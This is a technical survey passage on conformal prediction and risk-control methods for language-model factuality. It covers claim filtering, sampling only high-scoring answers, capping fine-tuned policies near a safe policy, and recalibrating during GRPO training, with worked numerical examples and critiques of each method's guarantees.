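1. The model writes an answer, and a second prompt splits it into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In one version, the model writes five alternative answers, and the score counts how many of them support the claim.
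3. The system deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below a threshold q.
4. The model merges the remaining claims into prose.

To calibrate q, annotators mark each claim in the calibration answers as true or false. An answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because deleting every claim at or below that confidence removes all the errors. If the claims have confidences 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the third is false, the score is 3, and the deletion also removes the last claim, even if it is true. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores, and the text left after deleting claims up to the threshold has no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

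The threshold does not affect the original answer, so one annotated set is enough to determine which claims would remain at every threshold. The guarantee assumes that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims. For users who doubt this assumption, Mohri and Hashimoto provide a version in which annotators judge the merged texts instead, which takes more work.

They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. Filtering raised the share of biographies without false claims from about a quarter to about 80 percent and kept around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google's search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised correctness by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about a tenth gave a similar gain. Across 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test examples, the measured share of correct outputs had a standard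 deviation of about 9 points. This is in line with the theoretical values for samples of this size, about 7 points at α = 0.10 and 11 at α = 0.20.

Deleting claims cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one problem, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly evaluated the second term as i and got 3i. The filter removed the false step and the total, leaving the reader to evaluate i + i⁻²⁵ + i. In another case, the filter removed every claim from an athlete's biography, and the system replied that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine.

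Later work on systems that retrieve documents before answering found similar losses. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that stricter targets raised the share of fully supported answers in all six configurations, but left fewer claims and in some settings produced many empty answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that ordinary factuality measures give empty answers high scores, and proposes reporting how often the output is non-empty and sufficient to answer the question. It also reports that current filters are not robust to distribution shift or distractors.

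### Sampling only high-scoring answers

*Conformal Steering of LLMs via Posterior Sampling* keeps or rejects whole answers, so the sentences in each answer stay together. A scoring model estimates the probability that each claim is correct, assuming the earlier claims are correct. The answer's score S is the product of these estimates. Twenty claims with estimates of 0.95 give a score of only 0.36, so a long answer can pass a high threshold only if the estimates for its claims are very high.

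The method calibrates the threshold τ on labelled answers because real estimates are not reliable enough to simply set τ to 1 − α. If the estimates were perfectly calibrated, that threshold would be enough, because at least a 1 − α share of the accepted answers would be entirely correct.

The sampler starts from a mixture. With probability β it abstains, for example by saying that it doesn't know, and otherwise it draws an answer from the base model. It then conditions this mixture on passing the threshold. Abstentions always pass, so the total probability that survives is

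Z(τ) = β + (1 − β) × P_base(S ≥ τ),

which is different for each prompt but never below β. The density ratio of the conditioned sampler to the mixture is 1/Z(τ) for an output that passes and 0 for one that doesn't.

This ratio is at most 1/β, or 10 when β = 0.1, however long the answer is. It doesn't grow with length the way token-by-token ratios do, because conditioning on the finished answer keeps the relative probabilities of the surviving answers the same as under the base model. COFT's token-by-token filter can change those relative probabilities.

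Let the loss be 1 if an answer contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, including for abstentions. The expected loss of the conditioned sampler on one prompt is then

(1 − β) × P_base(S ≥ τ and the answer contains a false claim) / Z(τ).

The base model's samples are enough to estimate both probabilities. If K of M samples pass the threshold and F of those contain a false claim, the estimated risk is

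Ĥ(τ) = [(1 − β)F/M] / [β + (1 − β)K/M].

### Five samples for one prompt

Suppose the base model writes five answers to a prompt and β = 0.1, so each answer has probability 0.18 and abstention has probability 0.10. The answers' scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20. The first and third answers are correct, and the others each contain a false claim.

| Threshold τ | Answers that pass | Surviving probability | Chance of abstaining | Estimated risk | Monotone envelope |
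|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.00 | 10% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.82 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.64 | 16% | 28% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.46 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At τ = 0.5, three answers pass and one of them is false, so the risk is 0.18/0.64, or 28 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes a correct answer, so the risk rises to 39 percent because the false answer makes up more of the remaining probability.

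Conformal risk control does not allow such a rise, so the method replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This is the monotone envelope that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed. In experiments with 20 samples per prompt, the risk curves were already close to monotone, so the envelope made the method only slightly more conservative.

The calibrated threshold τ̂ comes from the usual conformal risk control rule, with the envelopes as the losses and 1 as their upper bound. The guarantee averages over prompts, so the prompt in the table could still have a risk of 39 percent at the chosen threshold if the risk on other prompts is low enough.

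Taking the envelope after averaging the curves would be less strict than taking a separate envelope for each prompt. Suppose one prompt's risk rises from 20 to 40 percent between two thresholds while another's falls from 40 to 20. The average risk is 30 percent at both thresholds, and so is its envelope. With separate envelopes, the average at the lower threshold is 40 percent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares the two approaches and notes that the rule for averaging first omits the finite-sample correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only an asymptotic guarantee for their algorithm without separate envelopes, so a guarantee with a limited number of prompts requires separate envelopes.

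### Why the user cannot simply reweight the calibration set

Weighted conformal prediction needs a deployment distribution that stays fixed during calibration, but here the distribution depends on the threshold. The usual proof defines a hypothetical threshold using all n + 1 examples, including the deployed answer. That answer must come from the sampler that the hypothetical threshold defines, so the definition is circular.

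An imaginary extra answer to the deployed prompt, drawn from the unfiltered mixture, avoids the circularity. The user never needs to generate it. This answer and the calibration answers come from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable, and the hypothetical threshold can depend on all of them. The density ratio is part of the loss, and the denominator stays fixed at n + 1.

In an idealised version of the method, the user has one answer per prompt and knows the surviving probability at every threshold. Each weighted loss can then be as large as 1/β, so the correction for the unknown deployed loss is 1/β instead of 1. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.10, the user needs at least 99 prompts for the rule to select any threshold, and with exactly 99, every weighted loss must be zero at that threshold. With M samples per prompt, the user does not need to know the surviving probability, and the correction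 falls to 1 because the estimated risk for a prompt never exceeds 1.

Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in weighted conformal prediction, would give a similar threshold in a large sample, since that sum is n + 1 on average. The researchers found little difference in practice. They use the fixed denominator n + 1 because their proof covers it.

### Choosing from a batch or from the whole model

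The finite-sample guarantee applies to a system that repeats the calibration procedure for each new prompt. The system draws M fresh answers from the base model, scores them, and rejects those below τ̂. It then randomly returns one of the survivors or abstains, with weight (1 − β)/M on each survivor and β on abstention. At τ = 0.6, the system in the table would return each of the two surviving answers 39 percent of the time and abstain 22 percent of the time.

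For this system, the expected loss is at most α for any number of samples per prompt, as long as calibration and deployment use the same number. As in the method of Quach and colleagues, the threshold only selects from a batch the model has already generated, so the finite-sample guarantee doesn't depend on how accurately the batch represents the model.

Accuracy matters if the user wants to sample from the true conditioned distribution, for example by drawing from the mixture until an output passes. For that sampler, the paper proves only that the expected loss is at most α in the limit as the number of samples per calibration prompt grows. Collecting more prompts does not remove the need for many samples per prompt.

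Suppose that, on a hard prompt, 1 percent of the base model's answers pass the threshold, and all of those contain a false claim. With β = 0.1, the true conditioned sampler gives a false answer 8.3 percent of the time. In a batch of 20, usually no answer passes and the system abstains, so the average risk is only 5.9 percent. Calibrating on such batches therefore underestimates the risk of the true sampler.

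The gap is much wider when β is small. With β = 0.001, the batch system gives a false answer 18 percent of the time and the true sampler 91 percent of the time. The true sampler keeps drawing until a sample passes, and false answers pass about ten times as often as it abstains.

The proof of the asymptotic result gives no useful guarantee at this batch size. Its bound on the error in a prompt's risk includes the error in the estimated share of answers that pass, multiplied by 81 at β = 0.1 and by about 9,800 at β = 0.01. With 20 samples, that share can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even at β = 0.1 the bound can be far above 100 percent.

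### What happened with a small abstention probability

An experiment on the biography data tested this problem. Calibration used 20 samples per prompt, while the deployed sampler drew up to 50 outputs, stopping when one passed. If none passed, the optimistic fallback abstained and the pessimistic one returned a false answer. The true sampler's behaviour should lie between these two cases, although the paper calls this only a coarse approximation.

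With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the system met its targets even under the pessimistic fallback. With smaller values, it missed high factuality targets because more prompts used up their 50 attempts. If none of the model's answers to a prompt can pass, the chance of drawing no abstention in 50 attempts is 0.5 percent at β = 0.1 but 61 percent at β = 0.01. With abstention as the fallback, the system met its targets at every β tested, so abstention is the better fallback for a developer who limits the number of attempts.

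A smaller β also leads to a stricter threshold, because abstentions then lower the estimated risk by less. In the five-answer example at τ = 0.6, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the estimated risk from 39 to 49 percent. The stricter threshold partly offsets the loss of abstentions. In the experiments, it made the remaining answers more likely to be entirely factual, except where the pessimistic fallback had caused the system to miss its targets.

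### Biographies and mathematics problems

The main experiments used the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at 4-bit weight precision. It generated 20 answers at temperature 0.8 for each of 682 biography prompts from the FActScore dataset and 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. GPT-4o scored the claims, and β was 0.1. In each of ten random splits, the researchers tested on 50 prompts and calibrated on the remaining 632 biographies or 450 problems.

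They compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. It treated each sentence as a claim and deleted low-scoring sentences. It used no separate models to split the text or merge what was left. The generation prompts asked for short sentences that each contained one fact or reasoning step.

Both methods met the factuality target at every level on both datasets. The conditioned sampler's measured factuality was also close to its target, so the envelope made it only slightly more conservative than necessary. At targets below about 40 percent for biographies and 50 percent for mathematics, the base model was accurate enough without filtering. The researchers calculated the conditioned sampler's risk from the 20 stored answers for each test prompt, so this result supports the batch guarantee but provides little evidence about the true sampler.

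The guarantee also depends on the error labels, which came from GPT-5.4. It judged the biographies against Wikipedia articles and the mathematics against reference solutions. Its instructions for biographies defined a true line as one the article supports and a false line as one the article contradicts, and allowed no other label for factual claims. A claim that the article doesn't mention has no clear label under these rules, yet the calibrated threshold depends on how GPT-5.4 labelled it.

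The two methods differed more in the usefulness of their answers. On mathematics, an answer counted as complete if it reached the correct final result, and abstentions counted as incomplete. The conditioned sampler started at a disadvantage because it abstains at least 10 percent of the time on every prompt. At targets of 60 percent and above, however, claim filtering very often produced incomplete solutions, while the conditioned sampler's rate of complete answers fell less. Among its non-abstaining answers, the share of complete solutions rose with the target. Claim filtering deletes doubtful steps, which usually breaks a solution, but the conditioned sampler can choose another sample that works.

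For biographies, the comparison depends on how heavily refusals are penalized. GPT-5.4 rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. Among answers that did not abstain, the conditioned sampler's ratings fell less as the target rose, mainly because its answers stayed more complete and helpful. Both methods' answers remained fluent. Claim filtering scored higher when the average included abstentions, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily edited biography above no biography. Human users might judge this differently.

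At intermediate targets, the two methods returned about the same number of claims per prompt. Claim filtering removed some claims from most answers, while the conditioned sampler gave full answers to easy prompts and often abstained on hard ones. On biographies, the answers it did give were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from claim filtering.

This can happen even though the factuality guarantee holds, because abstentions count as correct. If α = 0.10 and the system abstains half the time, up to 20 percent of the answers it gives may contain a false claim. A developer who wants that rate to be at most 10 percent would need a different guarantee.

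In further tests, the system met its factuality targets both when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's stated confidence with its token probabilities and when they used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a smaller scorer. The choice of scorer and base model mainly affects how useful the answers are, provided the user calibrates with the models that will run in deployment.

### Which settings must stay the same

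The density ratio corrects only for rejecting low-scoring answers. Calibration and deployment must therefore use the same base policy, including the generation prompt and temperature. They must also use the same scoring model, scoring prompt and method of dividing text into claims.

In the five-answer example, suppose a higher temperature lowers the probability of the best answer from 20 to 10 percent and raises the probability of the false answer with score 0.70 from 20 to 30 percent. The risk in the true conditioned sampler rises from 39 to 59 percent, but monitoring the pass rate would not reveal this, because the same share of answers passes a threshold of 0.6. Correcting for the new temperature would require the ratios between the two base policies' probabilities, which can grow with every token.

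How often the batch system returns a false answer depends on how many samples it draws. If each of the five answers has a 20 percent chance on each draw, a system that draws one sample returns a false answer 18 percent of the time at τ = 0.6. That rate approaches 39 percent as the batch grows, because the system finds a passing answer more often and abstains less. A threshold calibrated with one sample per prompt would therefore be too lenient for a system that draws 20.

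Redrawing whenever the system abstains also changes the policy. At τ = 0.6, one of the two answers that pass the filter is false, so a system that redrew until it could answer this prompt would give a false answer half the time.

The user can change α and β without collecting new samples, because the stored scores and labels are enough to recompute the envelopes and the threshold. On-policy grid testing would need new rollouts for each candidate threshold. The researchers add that their scores can cluster at two extremes, which makes a suitable grid hard to choose in advance. However, their method needs many labels at the start. Calibrating on 632 biographies with 20 samples each means labelling 12,640 answers, which is practical with an automated grader but expensive with human reviewers.

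Claim filtering also needs its scores to be computed the same way in calibration and deployment. Mohri and Hashimoto generated the main answers at temperature 0 and the five alternatives at temperature 1. Changing only the temperature for the alternatives would leave the main answer unchanged, but the alternatives might support different claims. The confidence scores would then change, and the old threshold could keep claims it used to delete.

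## Fine-tuned policies held close to a safe one

After fine-tuning, a user may have labelled rollouts from the old policy but none from the new one. Deploying the new policy to collect some could cause the errors the user wants to prevent. Reweighting the old rollouts avoids this, but if fine-tuning has changed the policy a lot, a few weights become very large. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, and uses the old rollouts to set the limit.

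### Capping the new policy

For each prompt, the method compares the probability of an answer a under the old, safe policy with its probability under the new one. The capped policy is

p_β(a) = min(p_new(a), β · p_safe(a)) / ψ(β),

where ψ(β) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large enough β leaves the new policy unchanged, and a small enough one restores the safe policy.

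Suppose every prompt is the same question and the model can give a brief, a detailed or a speculative answer. The safe policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the new policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Brief answers contain a false claim 2 percent of the time, detailed ones 5 percent and speculative ones 40 percent. In the table, an answer's weight is its capped probability divided by its probability under the safe policy.

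| β | Brief | Detailed | Speculative | Largest weight | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (safe policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 14.1% |
| 5 (new policy) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 21.9% |

Lowering β keeps the model's behaviour closer to the safe policy and shrinks the weights, so the old rollouts give a more reliable estimate of the risk. The largest weight is β/ψ(β), which can exceed β because rescaling raises every probability.

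A smaller β doesn't always mean fewer errors. Detailed answers have probability 0.30 under both original policies but 0.50 under the capped policy at β = 1. If the detailed answers were the false ones, the capped policy would make more errors than either original policy. The risk is therefore not monotone in β, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply.

### Choosing the cap from old rollouts

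To choose β, the user tests a list of values in ascending order.

1. Give each calibration rollout its weight wᵢ under the current β.
2. Add an imaginary deployed rollout with the largest possible weight w_max and the largest possible loss B.
3. Compute the weighted average loss, (Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).
4. Stop at the first β for which this average exceeds α, and deploy the one before it.

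With 1,000 safe rollouts in exactly the example's proportions, the average is 9.98 percent at β = 1 and 14.4 percent at β = 2, so for α = 0.10 the user deploys β = 1. With 100 rollouts in the same proportions, the imaginary rollout has more weight in the average. This raises the average at β = 1 to 11.3 percent, so the user deploys β = 0.5.

The same data both estimate the risks and select the cap, so the procedure favours caps whose risk the sample underestimates. Prinster and colleagues account for this with an extra term. Their theorem bounds the expected loss by

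α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one example replaces another. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, one more false speculative answer would raise the average at β = 1 to 10.15 percent. The user would then choose 0.5, a relative change of 1. If replacing an example caused such a jump 2 percent of the time and otherwise changed nothing, ε would be 0.02 and the bound would be 11.8 percent. The cap ensures that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with β, which the proof needs, but ε still depends on the data and the list of values.

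### What the user must know

The safe policy's true risk must be at most α. Prinster and colleagues note that any existing policy or crude baseline that meets this condition will work, so a user who knows little can start with a loose α. When the smallest β fails the test, the method deploys the safe policy. This would happen with 20 rollouts in the example's proportions, because the safe policy's average would be 11.1 percent. The theorem assumes that such failures never occur.

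The user must also be able to compute each rollout's probability under both policies, including the effects of temperature and top-p. This is possible with open weights but not with a hosted model that doesn't expose its token probabilities. Formally, all the policies must be able to generate the same texts. Mixing a small share of the safe policy into the new one ensures that the new policy can generate everything the safe one can. The cap gives probability zero to any text the safe policy never generates. This avoids the missing-support problem in ordinary reweighting, but it also means the deployed model can't give answers the safe policy can't generate.

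The loss must lie between 0 and a known bound B, and the mix of prompts must stay the same. The calibration rollouts must also stay out of the training data, because the method's weights account for their effect on the deployed policy only through β.

### Several rounds of training

Once the capped policy is running, the user can label its rollouts, train again and cap the next policy. The calibration set then contains rollouts from several policies, each of which may depend on earlier data. Computing the exact weights requires considering every order in which the policies could have produced the rollouts, and the number of orders grows factorially.

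Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the old rollouts as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. If 600 rollouts came from the safe policy and 400 from the β = 1 policy in the example, the mixture gives speculative answers a probability of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.167 = 0.127. If a candidate policy gives them a probability of 0.25, each old speculative answer gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.127, or about 2.0. Dividing by the safe policy's probability alone would give 2.5.

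They estimate w_max as the largest weight among sampled texts, but the sample may miss a rare text with a larger weight. The theorem applies to exact weights, so it does not cover either approximation.

### Sampling long text

Rejection sampling avoids summing the capped probabilities of every possible text, which a user cannot do. One version draws a text from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β · p_safe/p_new). The other draws from the safe policy and accepts with probability min(1, p_new/(β · p_safe)). The first accepts a share ψ(β) of draws and the second a share ψ(β)/β. In the example, these shares are 40 and 80 percent at β = 0.5, and 70 and 35 percent at β = 2. Drawing from the safe policy is therefore more efficient when β is below 1 and less efficient when it is above 1.

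Long texts are harder because small differences between the policies accumulate over many tokens. Suppose every token is a choice between two options, which the safe policy picks with equal probability and the new policy picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 1, the sampler accepts about 11 percent of draws for texts of 256 tokens, but only about one in 800 for texts of 1,024 tokens. The largest weight is the inverse of this acceptance rate, so it rises from about 9 to about 800. A smaller β would make both the acceptance rate and the largest weight manageable, but the deployed policy would then hardly differ from the safe one.

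Prinster and colleagues also suggest a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which compares each new draw with the current text and keeps the better-suited one more often. It avoids the worst-case bound that rejection sampling needs, but its output approaches the capped distribution only over many steps, so stopping early introduces an error that the guarantee does not cover.

ψ(β) differs from prompt to prompt, and the weights must reflect this. The paper's formulas estimate a single ψ(β) from pooled samples, so they suit a task with one fixed context better than a chat system.

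### Experiments with language models

Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on a language model that writes artificial sequences, in a task that imitates protein design. Each sequence has 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and its score depends on how fully it contains four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring tokens make a sequence infeasible, and an infeasible sequence has a loss of 1.

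They first ran a genetic algorithm from one feasible sequence, then trained Pythia, a small model with 14 million parameters, on the improvements the algorithm found. The trained model was the safe policy. In each later round, they sampled sequences, scored them and fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs. They capped each new policy before sampling from it.

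The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80 percent without the cap but followed the chosen α with it, and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones. An error rate of 60 percent can be acceptable in a search where each failure wastes one evaluation, but not in a medical chatbot. The experiment compared capped training only with uncapped training, so it does not show whether a well-tuned penalty for moving away from the safe policy would have done as well.

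The paper's other language experiment uses medical questions but does not change the policy. It tests a filter that deletes doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 questions. The loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, which is not monotone in the threshold. The threshold rule averages the losses over all questions, then takes a single monotone envelope of the average, and it includes a finite-sample correction. Over 25 random splits and targets from 0.5 to 10 percent, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target. With this rule, the filter kept at least as many true claims as it did with Learn then Test or with a separate monotone envelope for each question, though Learn then Test offers a stronger guarantee.

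The theorem for this rule assumes that each loss changes gradually with the threshold. Deleting a claim makes the loss jump, so the theorem doesn't apply to this filter and the good results are only empirical.

### A guarantee for each deployment

Control in expectation averages over calibration sets, so an individual deployment can still exceed the target risk. In the three-answer example, the estimated risk at β = 1 has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 rollouts, so a policy with 11 percent risk can easily appear to meet the target.

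Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* and aim for a policy whose risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. (They describe the earlier guarantee as exactly α, leaving out its stability term.) Their method chooses from a finite list of candidate policies, which may differ, for example, in temperature.

1. Estimate each candidate's risk from the weighted old rollouts.
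2. Find a margin q such that, with probability 1 − δ, no candidate's true risk exceeds its estimate by more than q.
3. Keep the candidates whose estimate plus q is at most α.
4. Deploy one of these, or the safe policy if none remains.

The margin covers all candidates at once, so the user can choose any candidate that passes. In the three-answer example, a margin of 1.5 points would rule out β = 1, with a total of 11.5 percent, but allow β = 0.5, with a total of 9.5 percent.

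If the user knew the exact q, the guarantee would hold for any sample size. Guo and colleagues instead estimate q with a bootstrap, which multiplies the contributions of the data by random numbers to simulate how much the estimates could vary. With this estimate, they prove only that the probability of deploying an unsafe policy is at most δ in the limit, as the number of rounds grows. This result does not guarantee safety in the first few rounds, when the user has the least data. The bound also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one unsafe policy in 20 rounds could be much higher than 5 percent.

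Guo and colleagues also replace the mixture approximation for the weights. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives each rollout, with a row for each policy and a column for each rollout. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and the last row provides the weights for the new policy.

The approximation makes the weights too even when there are few rollouts. With one old rollout and one imaginary new one, exact weights of 80 and 20 percent become 67 and 33 percent. The error shrinks with more data. With 100 old rollouts from one policy and one imaginary new one, a rollout that should have ten times the weight of each of the others has an exact share of 9.1 percent and an approximate share of 8.5 percent. Guo and colleagues found the approximation error to be small in their own tests. They also report that the full method kept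 risk within its target on simulated decision problems, a question-answering benchmark for safety, and medical claim filtering.

A user who can collect fresh labels can get a high-probability guarantee from a finite sample by freezing the candidates and applying Learn then Test. This requires running each candidate, even if only in a setting where errors do no harm.

### Recalibrating while the model trains

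When mathematics problems have known answers, new rollouts are easy to check, so the user can recalibrate during training instead of limiting the policy. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses its thresholds to set how many answers the model samples for each training question. Three of these researchers also wrote the paper on COFT.

C-GRPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a fixed group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. If the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, the model learns nothing from comparing them. C-GRPO starts with two answers and increases the group to 4, 8, 16 or 32 only if necessary.

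1. The current model writes 32 answers to each of 200 calibration questions.
2. For each group size, the nonconformity score of the correct answer is the share of samples that give a more common answer, plus a random fraction of the correct answer's own share. If the correct answer never appears, the score is 1.
3. The conformal quantile of these scores becomes the threshold for that group size.
4. During training, the model stops sampling when exactly one answer has a score within the threshold.
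5. Every 50 training steps, the procedure recalculates the thresholds with the updated model.

If the answer is 12 in six of eight samples and 15 in the other two, 12 scores 0 and 15 scores 0.75. The implementation drops the random fraction at this stage. With a threshold of 0.7, only 12 remains and sampling stops. For programming tasks, the score depends on how soon a sampled program passes its tests.

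On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, C-GRPO used an average of 10.4 samples per question by the end of 300 steps when training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 32 in ordinary GRPO. Training took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 11.7. Accuracy was 57.2 percent, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO, a difference that Fayyazi and colleagues attribute to noise. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed group of ten took 4.2 GPU-hours and reached 53.1 percent, so most of the time saved comes from using smaller groups. C-GRPO's practical advantage is that it finds a suitable group size without a search.

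### Why a frozen policy can still invalidate calibration

Fayyazi and colleagues argue that coverage holds at every checkpoint because the policy is fixed before each recalibration. This is correct for the starting model, which the calibration questions have not influenced, but not for later checkpoints if the same questions are reused. The first thresholds, set using these questions, determine how many answers the model samples in training, which changes its weight updates, so the model at step 50 depends on the calibration questions. Freezing the model does not remove this dependence, so exchangeability fails, as it does when thresholds for successive steps reuse the same prompts.

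A small example shows how this can reduce coverage. Suppose half of all questions are algebra and half are geometry, and the user calibrates on a single question with a 50 percent target. The question's subject can be inferred from the first threshold, and the resulting group sizes happen to improve the model only in that subject. At the next checkpoint, the calibration question always belongs to the improved subject, where scores are lower. A new question from the other subject is always a miss, and one from the same subject is a miss half the time, so the miss rate is 75 percent instead of 50. With a fresh calibration question, both questions are equally likely to belong to the improved subject, and the miss rate returns to 50 percent.

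The effect in C-GRPO is probably much smaller, because 200 questions influence training only through five thresholds and the miscoverage level α. But the coverage theorem does not bound this effect.

Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that their training loop reuses the calibration questions, and they propose two corrections. The first uses separate questions to choose α and to set the thresholds. This solves a different problem, which is that choosing both from the same scores also weakens the guarantee. Both sets of questions still influence training and are reused at the next checkpoint. The second correction divides α by the number of group sizes and checkpoints. This relies on adding up error probabilities, which is valid only if the guarantee holds at each checkpoint, and reuse prevents that.

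The second correction would also disable the method. On GSM8K, the starting α was 0.12. Dividing it by five group sizes and six calibrations gives 0.004, which is below 1/201, the minimum for 200 questions. Every threshold would be 1, so the model would always sample 32 answers. Without the correction for group sizes, the only guarantee for the size at which the model stops is that the correct answer is excluded at most 60 percent of the time.

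We cannot tell from the reported coverage how much harm reuse does. On six benchmarks, measured coverage was within 0.9 percentage points of its target. Fayyazi and colleagues compare this with a tolerance of 0.5 points, but that tolerance applies to coverage averaged over calibration sets. With one calibration set of 200 questions and 400 test questions, coverage typically deviates by about three points, so a loss of one or two points would be hard to detect. Six independent results would also rarely all be this close to their targets.

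Other details of the experiments are also inconsistent. The paper states that the starting model solved about 40 percent of GSM8K questions within 32 attempts. Its rule sets α to the share of unsolved questions plus 0.05, so the starting α should be about 0.65 rather than 0.12. The paper also describes 200 calibration questions and at least 200 test questions for every benchmark, but HumanEval has only 164 problems and GPQA-Diamond only 198.

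Using new calibration questions at each checkpoint would restore the guarantee for each group size, provided that the user chooses α on separate questions. Six calibrations would then need 1,200 questions for the thresholds instead of 200, but no extra sampling, because the model already generates new answers at each calibration. If the user needs valid thresholds only for the finished model, they can reuse questions during training and then calibrate once on an untouched set. This works because a wrong early stop during training releases no answer to anyone.
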